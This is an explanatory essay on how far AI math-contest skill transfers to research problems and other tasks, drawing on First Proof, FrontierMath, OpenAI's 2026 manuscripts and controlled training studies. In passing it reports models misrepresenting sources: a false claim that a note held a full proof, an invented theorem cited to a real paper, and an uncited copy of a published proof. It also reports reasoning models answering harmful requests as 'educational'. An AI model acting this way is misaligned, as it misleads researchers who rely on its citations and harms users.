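As soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-medal scores in 2025, several mathematicians objected that contest problems have little in common with research. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University made this objection in the Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, pointing out that contestants get nine hours for six problems, while a single research problem can take nine years. She also quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who said that when he arrived at Cambridge as a student with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there.

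Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, call contests an artificial domain. They think the most important parts of research are working out what question to ask and developing a framework for answering it. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on the dynamics Richard Hamilton invented to describe how such objects change.

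### What the objection predicts

Olympiad contestants have several advantages over researchers. They know that a solution exists, that it is short enough for an exam and that it requires only methods a keen student could have learned. They also receive the question ready-made. If the models' contest scores depended on these advantages, then the same models should:

- fail on most research problems, even when somebody states them precisely
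- do best when a published proof needs only small changes
- write arguments that sound right but break down at the step that requires something new
- contribute little to finding new questions and concepts

Riehl had already found that chatbots' answers about mathematics tended to be correct on standard topics and subtly wrong on current research. In her own field, every model she tried gave answers based on the false assumption that a theory which works for ordinary categories (a type of abstract structure) works the same way for certain infinite-dimensional ones.

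Her objection was about the models of 2025, so successes by later models can't refute it. They can only show whether the gap between contests and research lasted.

### Unpublished lemmas

First Proof, the project that Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians began in February 2026, tests models on research questions that mathematicians have already stated precisely. For the first round, the organisers chose ten questions from their own work, each with a proof of about five pages or less that they had not posted online. Most were lemmas, small results used to prove larger ones. The organisers published the questions and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February.

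Abouzaid and colleagues first tested the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to comments they later added to their paper, the best answers were correct only for questions 9 and 10. Both questions were closely related to published work. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its author had published in 2024. Question 10 was about speeding up a calculation, and the model's method was faster than the one that the question's author, Tamara Kolda, had found. Kolda then searched the literature and found the method's main idea in an earlier paper.

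Several of the wrong answers solved an easier problem. Question 3 required a random process that settles into given probabilities but isn't defined by their formula. The models proposed the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method that can produce any desired probabilities because it uses their formula. On question 1, ChatGPT relied on a note from the homepage of the question's author, Martin Hairer, and claimed that it contained a detailed proof, but the note had only a very short sketch. The note also shows how difficult it is to find research questions that have left no trace online.

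OpenAI tried the ten questions with a model it was still training, and its claims changed within days. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports one count of five probably correct answers and another of six, which added question 2. It describes six as the later count, but also reports that mathematicians had found possible holes in at least one of the six, which would better fit a correction from six to five. Either count is hard to compare with the organisers' count of two because OpenAI's models had worked alongside mathematicians during a week-long sprint, although the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

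### Two graded rounds

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran all the tests themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted unpublished results with proofs of at most eight pages. They tried each problem on leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers eventually chose.
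2. Each system had 24 hours to write its solutions, with no human help.
3. At least two experts reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it.
4. The editors rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The two upper ratings counted as a pass.

One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were university harnesses, programs that call a company's model many times and have it check and revise its work. The strongest, ProofCouncil, also used models from Anthropic and Google.

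The third round, in October, had ten new problems with proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks, so that a wrong solution would score lower than no submission. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for all five systems, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models they used.

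| Round | System | Main model | Solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
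| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Press reports credit the best system in June with "six or seven" solutions. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, attributes the uncertainty to answers on the borderline between passing and failing. Another reason is that ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers think it would probably have solved the problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. When First Proof says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems in October than in June, it is counting that missing solution.

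Ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. The exact 95% interval is 35% to 93% for seven out of ten, and 19% to 81% for five out of ten. The problems and the marking scheme also changed between rounds, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, advises against combining the two rounds into a single success rate. Still, in October at least one system solved each of the ten problems. The prediction that models would fail on most research problems held in the organisers' February trial, but by October it no longer held for the best systems.

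These results apply only to lemmas with fairly short proofs. The organisers tried to exclude problems that a standard approach or a similar published proof would solve, which made their tests harder than a random selection of such lemmas would have been.

### How close the solutions were to published proofs

The June results support the prediction that models do best near published work. In problem 2, Richard Schwartz asked for a variation on his own theorem about paper Möbius bands, which are strips joined at the ends after a half twist. He had proved that such a strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He now asked for the same limit for bands made of triangles that may stretch in certain ways, so citing his theorem was not enough.

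Schwartz had worked on the original question off and on for about four years. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could adapt it fairly quickly, but somebody who didn't know it might need years. Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same letters as labels, but didn't cite it.

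Problem 5 is a counterexample. The task was to determine whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The three mathematicians who posed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that the process can't. ProofCouncil proved this with a different argument and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Its main tool was a known lemma, so even this solution combined existing methods, but the referees considered the combination novel.

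ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's purported solution to the same problem contained the kind of mistake that Riehl had described. It cited a theorem as true at every point when the theorem holds only at almost every point, which hid the central difficulty. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. On problem 4, which no system solved, the model cited an earlier paper for a theorem that the paper doesn't contain. The invented theorem was practically the statement the model had to prove.

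The referees repeatedly found solutions that explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. Howlett reports that stamina is another of the models' strengths. In one case, a system carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

All four systems solved problem 7, which was probably the most like a contest problem. It fully defined a new kind of geometric object, and solvers had to determine whether a certain property always holds. Its authors spent two or three hours trying to prove that it does before looking for a counterexample, which they found immediately. A strong contestant might do well on such a problem after learning some topology. Contest skill is less obviously useful for problem 2, where a solver who knows the right paper already has most of the proof.

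### Problems with an answer to check

*Soohak* (2026) describes a larger test of 340 newly written problems at graduate level and close to research. In its May 2026 results, the best model averaged 30.39% over three attempts, and the best model that anyone can download averaged 13.87%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra by about four months, so they are a poor guide to the strongest current models.

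The benchmark also has 99 items that are invalid as written, and a model passes by refusing to answer them. Even strong models often tried to answer them. Models had shown a similar weakness with the false statements in BrokenArXiv. This weakness matters because researchers often start from a statement that turns out to be false or badly formulated.

Scores rose much further on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems written by experts. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra held the top score. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. Errors can't account for most of the rise,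 because even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would still have scored 58%.

Tier 4 resembles a contest in that each problem has a definite answer, a whole number or a formula, which a computer can mark. Abouzaid and colleagues note that this format also suits reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions, which is a reason for caution about an OpenAI model's score. The near-perfect result shows that research-level knowledge is no longer an obstacle to answering questions of this type, but Tier 4 doesn't test whether a model can write a proof.

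### Problems nobody had solved

Unlike competition problems, open problems come with no assurance that a solution exists. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five models on 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with 72 hours and a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another with a counterexample. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none.

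The researchers had to guess the price of GPT-6 Astra and guessed too low, so its unsuccessful attempts cost $545 to $572 each. The model disproved a third conjecture, but they left this result out of the official count because it cost $405, which was over budget. Even with almost twice the intended budget, the model failed on about 96% of the conjectures.

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems but hardly any of the Erdős conjectures. The conjectures are still open because people have tried to settle them and failed, so they are probably much harder on average than problems that one expert could write and solve for a benchmark. The lack of a known solution therefore can't be the only reason for the difference in results.

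A month later OpenAI published far more solutions to open problems. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, largely the work of a model that it had not released. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. They also report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. On these figures, the rate of full solutions is

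0.63 × 372 / 4,000 ≈ 5.9%

This is close to the result on the Erdős conjectures, although the problems and models differ. Both results suggest that a strong model fails on the great majority of open problems. But there are so many open problems that a 6% success rate still produced more than 200 claimed solutions, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation per claimed solution.

The list of successes would have been very misleading without the number of attempts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random selection of conjectures made by human mathematicians.

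### What outsiders have verified

Less than 24 hours after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to have serious errors, especially those without a Lean proof.

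About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. Lean can check that a proof is valid for the statement someone typed in, but people still have to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, Lean would accept a proof that "every even number that is also odd is the sum of two primes" because no such numbers exist, but the proof would have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture, the open problem about even numbers and primes. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

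The evidence is strongest for a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, and the manuscript claims to prove that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the result's Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so it is unlikely to differ from the manuscript's claim. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check. However, this result took more than the usual procedure, so it isn't typical of the collection.

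OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows that a valid Lean proof can leave doubts about the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

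In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in the sense that mathematicians require. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* questions whether this solves the advertised problem, arguing that the official problem statement does not accept this weak kind of existence without proof of further properties, which OpenAI has not provided.

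People may also accept a result without understanding it. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's result on a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his work, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. The same article reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. It says that researchers have verified the proof but doesn't name them or explain what they checked, so the claim needs better confirmation.

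Even the well-supported results leave part of the 2025 objection unanswered. Models can now solve some problems without assurance that a solution exists, but in most of these tests people supplied the questions. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Some mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because they doubt anyone at the company would have thought of such specific questions. If so, the manuscripts would be some evidence that the model can find questions, but Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked about this.

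### Whether Olympiad skill explains the research results

Contest scores and research scores both rose between 2025 and 2026, but this doesn't show that learning to solve contest problems made models better at research. Newer models had more training of every kind, more computation, and better software around them. Any of these changes could have raised both scores.

A model can be very good at Olympiad problems and still fail at research lemmas. Kimi K3 scored above the gold threshold on the 2026 IMO in both Das's and Cline's tests, but the Humanize system, which used Kimi K3, solved none of the ten problems in First Proof's October round. The reviewers considered the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

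The comparison isn't entirely fair to Kimi K3. The systems based on GPT-6 Astra could search the web and Humanize could not, which matters when a solution depends on finding the right paper. The harness may also have lowered Kimi K3's performance, since GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems on its own but only four with MerLean. Still, all ten of Humanize's solutions had major errors, and missing references alone are unlikely to explain all of them.

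If Olympiad skill isn't enough for research, it could still help. The systems that did best at First Proof used models from OpenAI's main line, which also score very highly in contests, so their results can't show how well a similar model without contest training would have done. To find out, researchers would need to change the contest training and keep everything else the same:

1. Take one model after pretraining and make three copies.
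2. Train one copy by reinforcement learning on contest problems. Train another with the same amount of computation on other checkable tasks, such as programming. Leave the third as it is.
3. Give all three the same unpublished lemmas, harness, web access and budget, and have experts mark the proofs without knowing which copy wrote them.

The contribution of contest training is then

(score of the contest-trained copy) − (score of the copy trained on other tasks)

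Suppose the copy trained on contest problems scores 40%, the copy trained on programming tasks scores 38%, and the untrained copy scores 15%. Reinforcement learning clearly helped, but contest problems were hardly better than programming tasks. If the programming-trained copy scored 16% instead, nearly all of the gain would come from training on contest problems. Comparing only the contest-trained and untrained copies couldn't distinguish these cases, because the difference is 25 points in both.

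This experiment would measure only the effect of contest training added after pretraining. Pretraining would already have exposed all three copies to many Olympiad solutions from the web, and removing those solutions would mean training a large model from scratch. Small models wouldn't work, since all three copies would probably score zero on research lemmas. Only a few companies have both the models and the computing power, and none seems to have published such a comparison.

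The test would also need many more problems than the 30 in First Proof's three main rounds. Researchers would need about 90 problems per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, if each copy worked on different problems. They would need fewer if all the copies attempted the same ones. *Soohak* is large enough and has a companion set of 702 problems that range from Olympiad level to early graduate mathematics. With both sets, researchers could see how far beyond contest problems the benefit of contest training extends.

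## From mathematics to other kinds of task

Small models can't prove research lemmas, but researchers can use them to test whether mathematical training helps with programming, science or following instructions. The term for such a benefit is transfer, an improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Measuring it requires two copies of the same model, only one of which gets the mathematical training:

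transfer from mathematics to programming = (programming score with the mathematical training) − (programming score without it)

A model that is good at both mathematics and programming may simply have trained on both, so its scores alone are no evidence of transfer. Scores in the two subjects can also rise together because newer models get more training of every kind. In both cases, nobody knows how well the model would have programmed without training on mathematics.

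### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 downloadable models that developers had trained to reason, mostly about mathematics. They used three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, programming and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. Their Transferability Index compares relative gains:

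relative gain on a test = (new score − base score) / base score

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means that, in relative terms, scores in the other group rose half as much as mathematics scores. A negative index means that scores in the other group fell while mathematics scores rose.

The training method predicted the index better than the model's size or family. Some models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions, usually from a stronger model, and others by reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine fine-tuned models in the main comparison had a negative index, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. Eight of the nine fine-tuned models improved on other kinds of reasoning, so their failure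 to transfer was mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

These models also differed in their training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, while the other received only a reward for each correct answer. The table gives the average of four tests in each group.

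| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all of these averages, while fine-tuning sharply lowered the average for simple tasks. But some individual scores are suspicious. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains invented facts, so guessing should get about half of them right. The fine-tuned copy scored 2.3%. Poor reasoning alone can't explain such a low score, so the copy probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could recognise.

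The gains are open to the same doubt. About two thirds of the improvement in other reasoning came from ACPBench, a planning test on which reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%. But in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same base model scored 54.3% on ACPBench before any extra training. Much of the apparent gain in planning therefore seems to depend on how researchers run the test.

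The index makes this problem worse, because a moderate gain on a low base score becomes a very large relative gain. On tasks that need little reasoning, the copy trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 29. Most of this came from CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

### A replication with mixed results

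Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, using nearly the same mathematics problems. The table shows by how many points each score changed.

| Test | Qwen, original experiment | Qwen, replication | Gemma, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
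| ACPBench (planning) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

Qwen also showed gains in science and programming, though smaller ones. It got worse at following instructions and spotting invented facts, both of which had improved in the earlier results. On a test of using software tools, Qwen lost 8 points while Gemma gained 9.

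The models also improved less at mathematics in the replication. Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.0% to 55.7% in the original experiment, but only from 14.3% to 33.1% in the replication. Gemma, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, improved only from 25.9% to 28.4%. A model that has barely improved at mathematics has little to transfer, so the Gemma results are weak evidence against transfer. They show, however, that the same training data can have different effects on different models.

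Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical model of why training might help with one task and harm another. They suppose that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning leaves only the strategies that the related training problems favour, and keeps their relative probabilities. If the model carries out every strategy without mistakes, then on a new task

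chance of success after training = P(the strategy is favoured and works) / P(the strategy is favoured)

where P gives the base model's probabilities on that task. Suppose the base model works through cases 20% of the time, sets up an equation 30% of the time and answers directly 50% of the time. Mathematical training favours cases and equations. If only working through cases succeeds on the new task, the chance of success doubles from 20% to 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. If only answering directly succeeds, it falls from 50% to zero.

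Real models don't narrow this sharply. The researchers had another model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy, and found that the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 with training. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. The model might have learned these strategies in training, or the base model might already use them, but too rarely for them to appear in so few attempts.

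### Whether worked solutions can transfer

Huan and colleagues' contrast between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning has held up less well than the finding that some transfer occurs. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports the same contrast on tasks that don't require reasoning, although even reinforcement learning brought only limited gains there. Two studies from 2026 suggest that fine-tuning failed partly because models got too little of it.

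In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics but little elsewhere, as in the earlier study. On several tests, its scores fell at first, then rose above the starting level as training continued. After eight passes, it had improved in science, programming and following instructions.

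They also trained one copy of the model on Countdown, a simple game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and another on mathematics solutions without the long reasoning that preceded them.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics, full reasoning | Mathematics, short solutions | Countdown, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 91.5% |
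| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 43.8% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 61.3% |

Training on Countdown, which requires no science and hardly any mathematics, helped more with science and programming than training on a varied set of mathematics problems with short solutions. Ren and colleagues suggest that habits such as checking a result and abandoning a bad approach carry over, whatever the subject of the training problems.

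But the long solutions came from Qwen3-32B, a finished model that can also program and answer science questions. A model trained to copy its reasoning may pick up habits that Qwen3-32B learned in those subjects. This would still be transfer from training on mathematics problems, but it wouldn't show that a model could develop the habits from mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning is a cleaner test, because the model learns from its own attempts.

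The benefits also depended on the model. The smaller Qwen3-8B-Base gained 9 points in science but only about 2 each in programming and following instructions. Even weaker models tended to produce longer answers without much improvement. Long reasoning also made models less safe. Their reasoning sometimes led them to answer harmful requests, for example by concluding that the answer was for educational purposes.

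Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave fine-tuning too few examples. Reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at each problem, whereas fine-tuning often uses only one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, which raised its average on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8% to 43.8%. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem produced a lower average. Fine-tuning on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, produced about the same average as reinforcement learning.

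The best mixture did even better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from the model that Hou and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning. The result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning, though it suggests that the variety of examples matters. They identified 138 solution methods in the data, and larger sets included more of the rare ones. Models trained on those larger sets used the rare methods more often on other kinds of reasoning.

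Here too, some scores probably reflect the form of the answers. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, has questions with up to ten options. The base model scored 9.2%, roughly what guessing would achieve, and one fine-tuned copy scored 1.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7%. The model must have become better at using or expressing knowledge it already had, because a model doesn't learn that much science, law and history from mathematics problems.

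### Whether mathematics is special

A gain after mathematical training is weak evidence about mathematics in particular if any reasoning practice has the same effect. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four fields, and then tested each copy in all four. One field was logic, with problems about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

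| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Problems about knights and knaves improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics problems did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that any of the four kinds of practice brought it out. Training on puzzles helped most with science. But the science test has four options per question, and training on mathematics raised the score only from 10.7% to 19.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. At least some of that gain probably came from giving more answers in the right form.

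The order of training also mattered. A copy trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics lowered this to 25.4%, while a copy trained on mathematics before science scored 40.8%. Adding mathematics to a model's training could therefore improve or worsen its performance in science, depending on when it is added.

Transfer into mathematics also extends to harder problems. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and then trained it further on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model solved 16% of a set of hard Olympiad-style problems at least once in 32 attempts. Afterwards it solved 36%, although neither stage included any mathematics problems.

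Training on mathematics seems to transfer better than training on programming. *Falcon-H1R* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model, reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone generalised much better than on programming alone. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in models that learn to pick the best of several solutions. Practice with mathematics solutions improved their choice of programs, but practice with programs hardly helped with mathematics. One possible reason is that rewards are less reliable in programming, because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests.

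The models in these controlled experiments have at most 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest downloadable models. The experiments show that mathematical training can improve other kinds of reasoning, but they can't show how much of a leading model's ability in science or programming comes from that training.

### Sutskever's two students

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, explained why he expected little transfer from contests to other tasks. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked to him that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever responded by comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does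 very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career.

Sutskever thinks models are like the student who practised for 10,000 hours, but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate more variations. He concluded that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever's comparison, like Chollet's comparison of learners, works because a student who needed less practice to do well probably has more talent. But it doesn't show that the other student's practice was useless outside contests, or that 9,900 more hours would have harmed the talented one. The comparison is a good reason not to infer broad ability from a contest score, but it isn't evidence that contest training fails to transfer. Sutskever supported his conclusion with three further claims, and the evidence for them varies.

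**Training that imitates tests.** Companies have teams that build reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with rewards. Sutskever thinks these teams take inspiration from public tests, perhaps inadvertently, because they want new models to score well. He based this partly on what he had heard. Later evidence is indirect but fits his claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 had uneven results on private games after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public.

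**Inefficient use of data.** Sutskever pointed out that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on, but understands what they know more deeply. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but it gives them little help with a subject like mathematics, as Chollet also argued. Patel suggested that pretraining might already give models the equivalent of those 10,000 hours, but Sutskever doubted that pretraining has any human counterpart.

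The difference in the amount of data has clearly persisted since 2025, but models can now learn new tasks more quickly after pretraining. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, 2,500 worked problems were enough to raise a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 14.7% to 61.7%. In both cases, the models learned efficiently only after enormous and very inefficient earlier training.

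**Weak performance on ordinary work.** Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug. The model fixed it but introduced another, and when he pointed out the new bug, it brought back the old one. This example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is, and it concerned the models of 2025. His other evidence, that economic impact lagged far behind test scores, has several possible explanations. For example, companies may be slow to adopt new tools even when they work well. The successes on research problems in 2026 weaken the idea that models can only do well in contests, but research mathematics is also very different from ordinary work.

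Sutskever also speculated that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. Cheng and colleagues measured a fall in the number of strategies, which gives this some support, although their trained model also used strategies that its predecessor hadn't shown.

### OpenAI's case for mathematics

Researchers at OpenAI expect much more to carry over. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sebastian Bubeck argues that a proof requires long, consistent reasoning in which a single mistake ruins the result. A model that can do this must be able to find and correct its own errors, an ability that would also be valuable in biology or materials science. He compares it to education, where most students learn mathematics to think logically, not to write proofs later.

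Among the controlled studies, Ren and colleagues' Countdown experiment best supports this view, because the copy had practised checking and correcting itself on problems with almost no useful content. But a model that corrects its errors in a contest proof may not correct them elsewhere. When Bubeck's colleague Ernest Ryu solved a 42-year-old optimisation problem with ChatGPT's help, he had to catch the model's errors himself. A biologist may also need an experiment to discover a mistake, however carefully the model checks its reasoning.

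Bubeck also says that OpenAI's training methods are general, as does the team behind the company's 2025 IMO result. This isn't a claim about transfer, because a general method can still produce narrow systems, as AlphaZero's did for board games.

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Alexander Wei replied that the team had focused on general techniques for reinforcement learning, which he hoped would improve models in other fields. Noam Brown added that OpenAI still had to incorporate the work more broadly into its models. Neither claimed that training a model for the contest had itself improved its abilities in other fields.

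Wei and the commenter who called the IMO a "somewhat general domain" were both making predictions about methods, partly because proofs, like the results of many other tasks, are hard to check automatically. The later success of general models in research mathematics fits Wei's prediction. Sutskever could accept all of this and still object that the company has to build new training tasks for every field.

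### Why scores rise together

Models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at other things. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in another field almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

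Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The best single sum captured about half the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled these gaps with estimates based on similar models' scores, which could have made the common pattern look somewhat stronger.

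Epoch AI describes two worlds in which this could happen. In the "deep" world, performance on all the tasks depends on one underlying ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

A simple example shows how the contingent world could produce a strong common factor. Suppose companies have separate teams for mathematics and programming, and neither team's work helps the other. Both budgets grow every year, so that

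- mathematics score = growth + the mathematics team's own successes and failures
- programming score = growth + the programming team's own successes and failures

If the teams' own results are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the two scores across all models is

r = (variance from growth) / (variance from growth + variance from one team's own results)

If growth contributes a variance of 300 and each team's own results contribute 100, the correlation is 300 / 400 = 0.75. With ten fields of this kind, a single component would capture

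(1 + 9 × 0.75) / 10 = 77.5%

of the variance in standardised scores, even though there is no transfer at all. Among models with the same budgets, the variance from growth would be zero, and the correlation would vanish.

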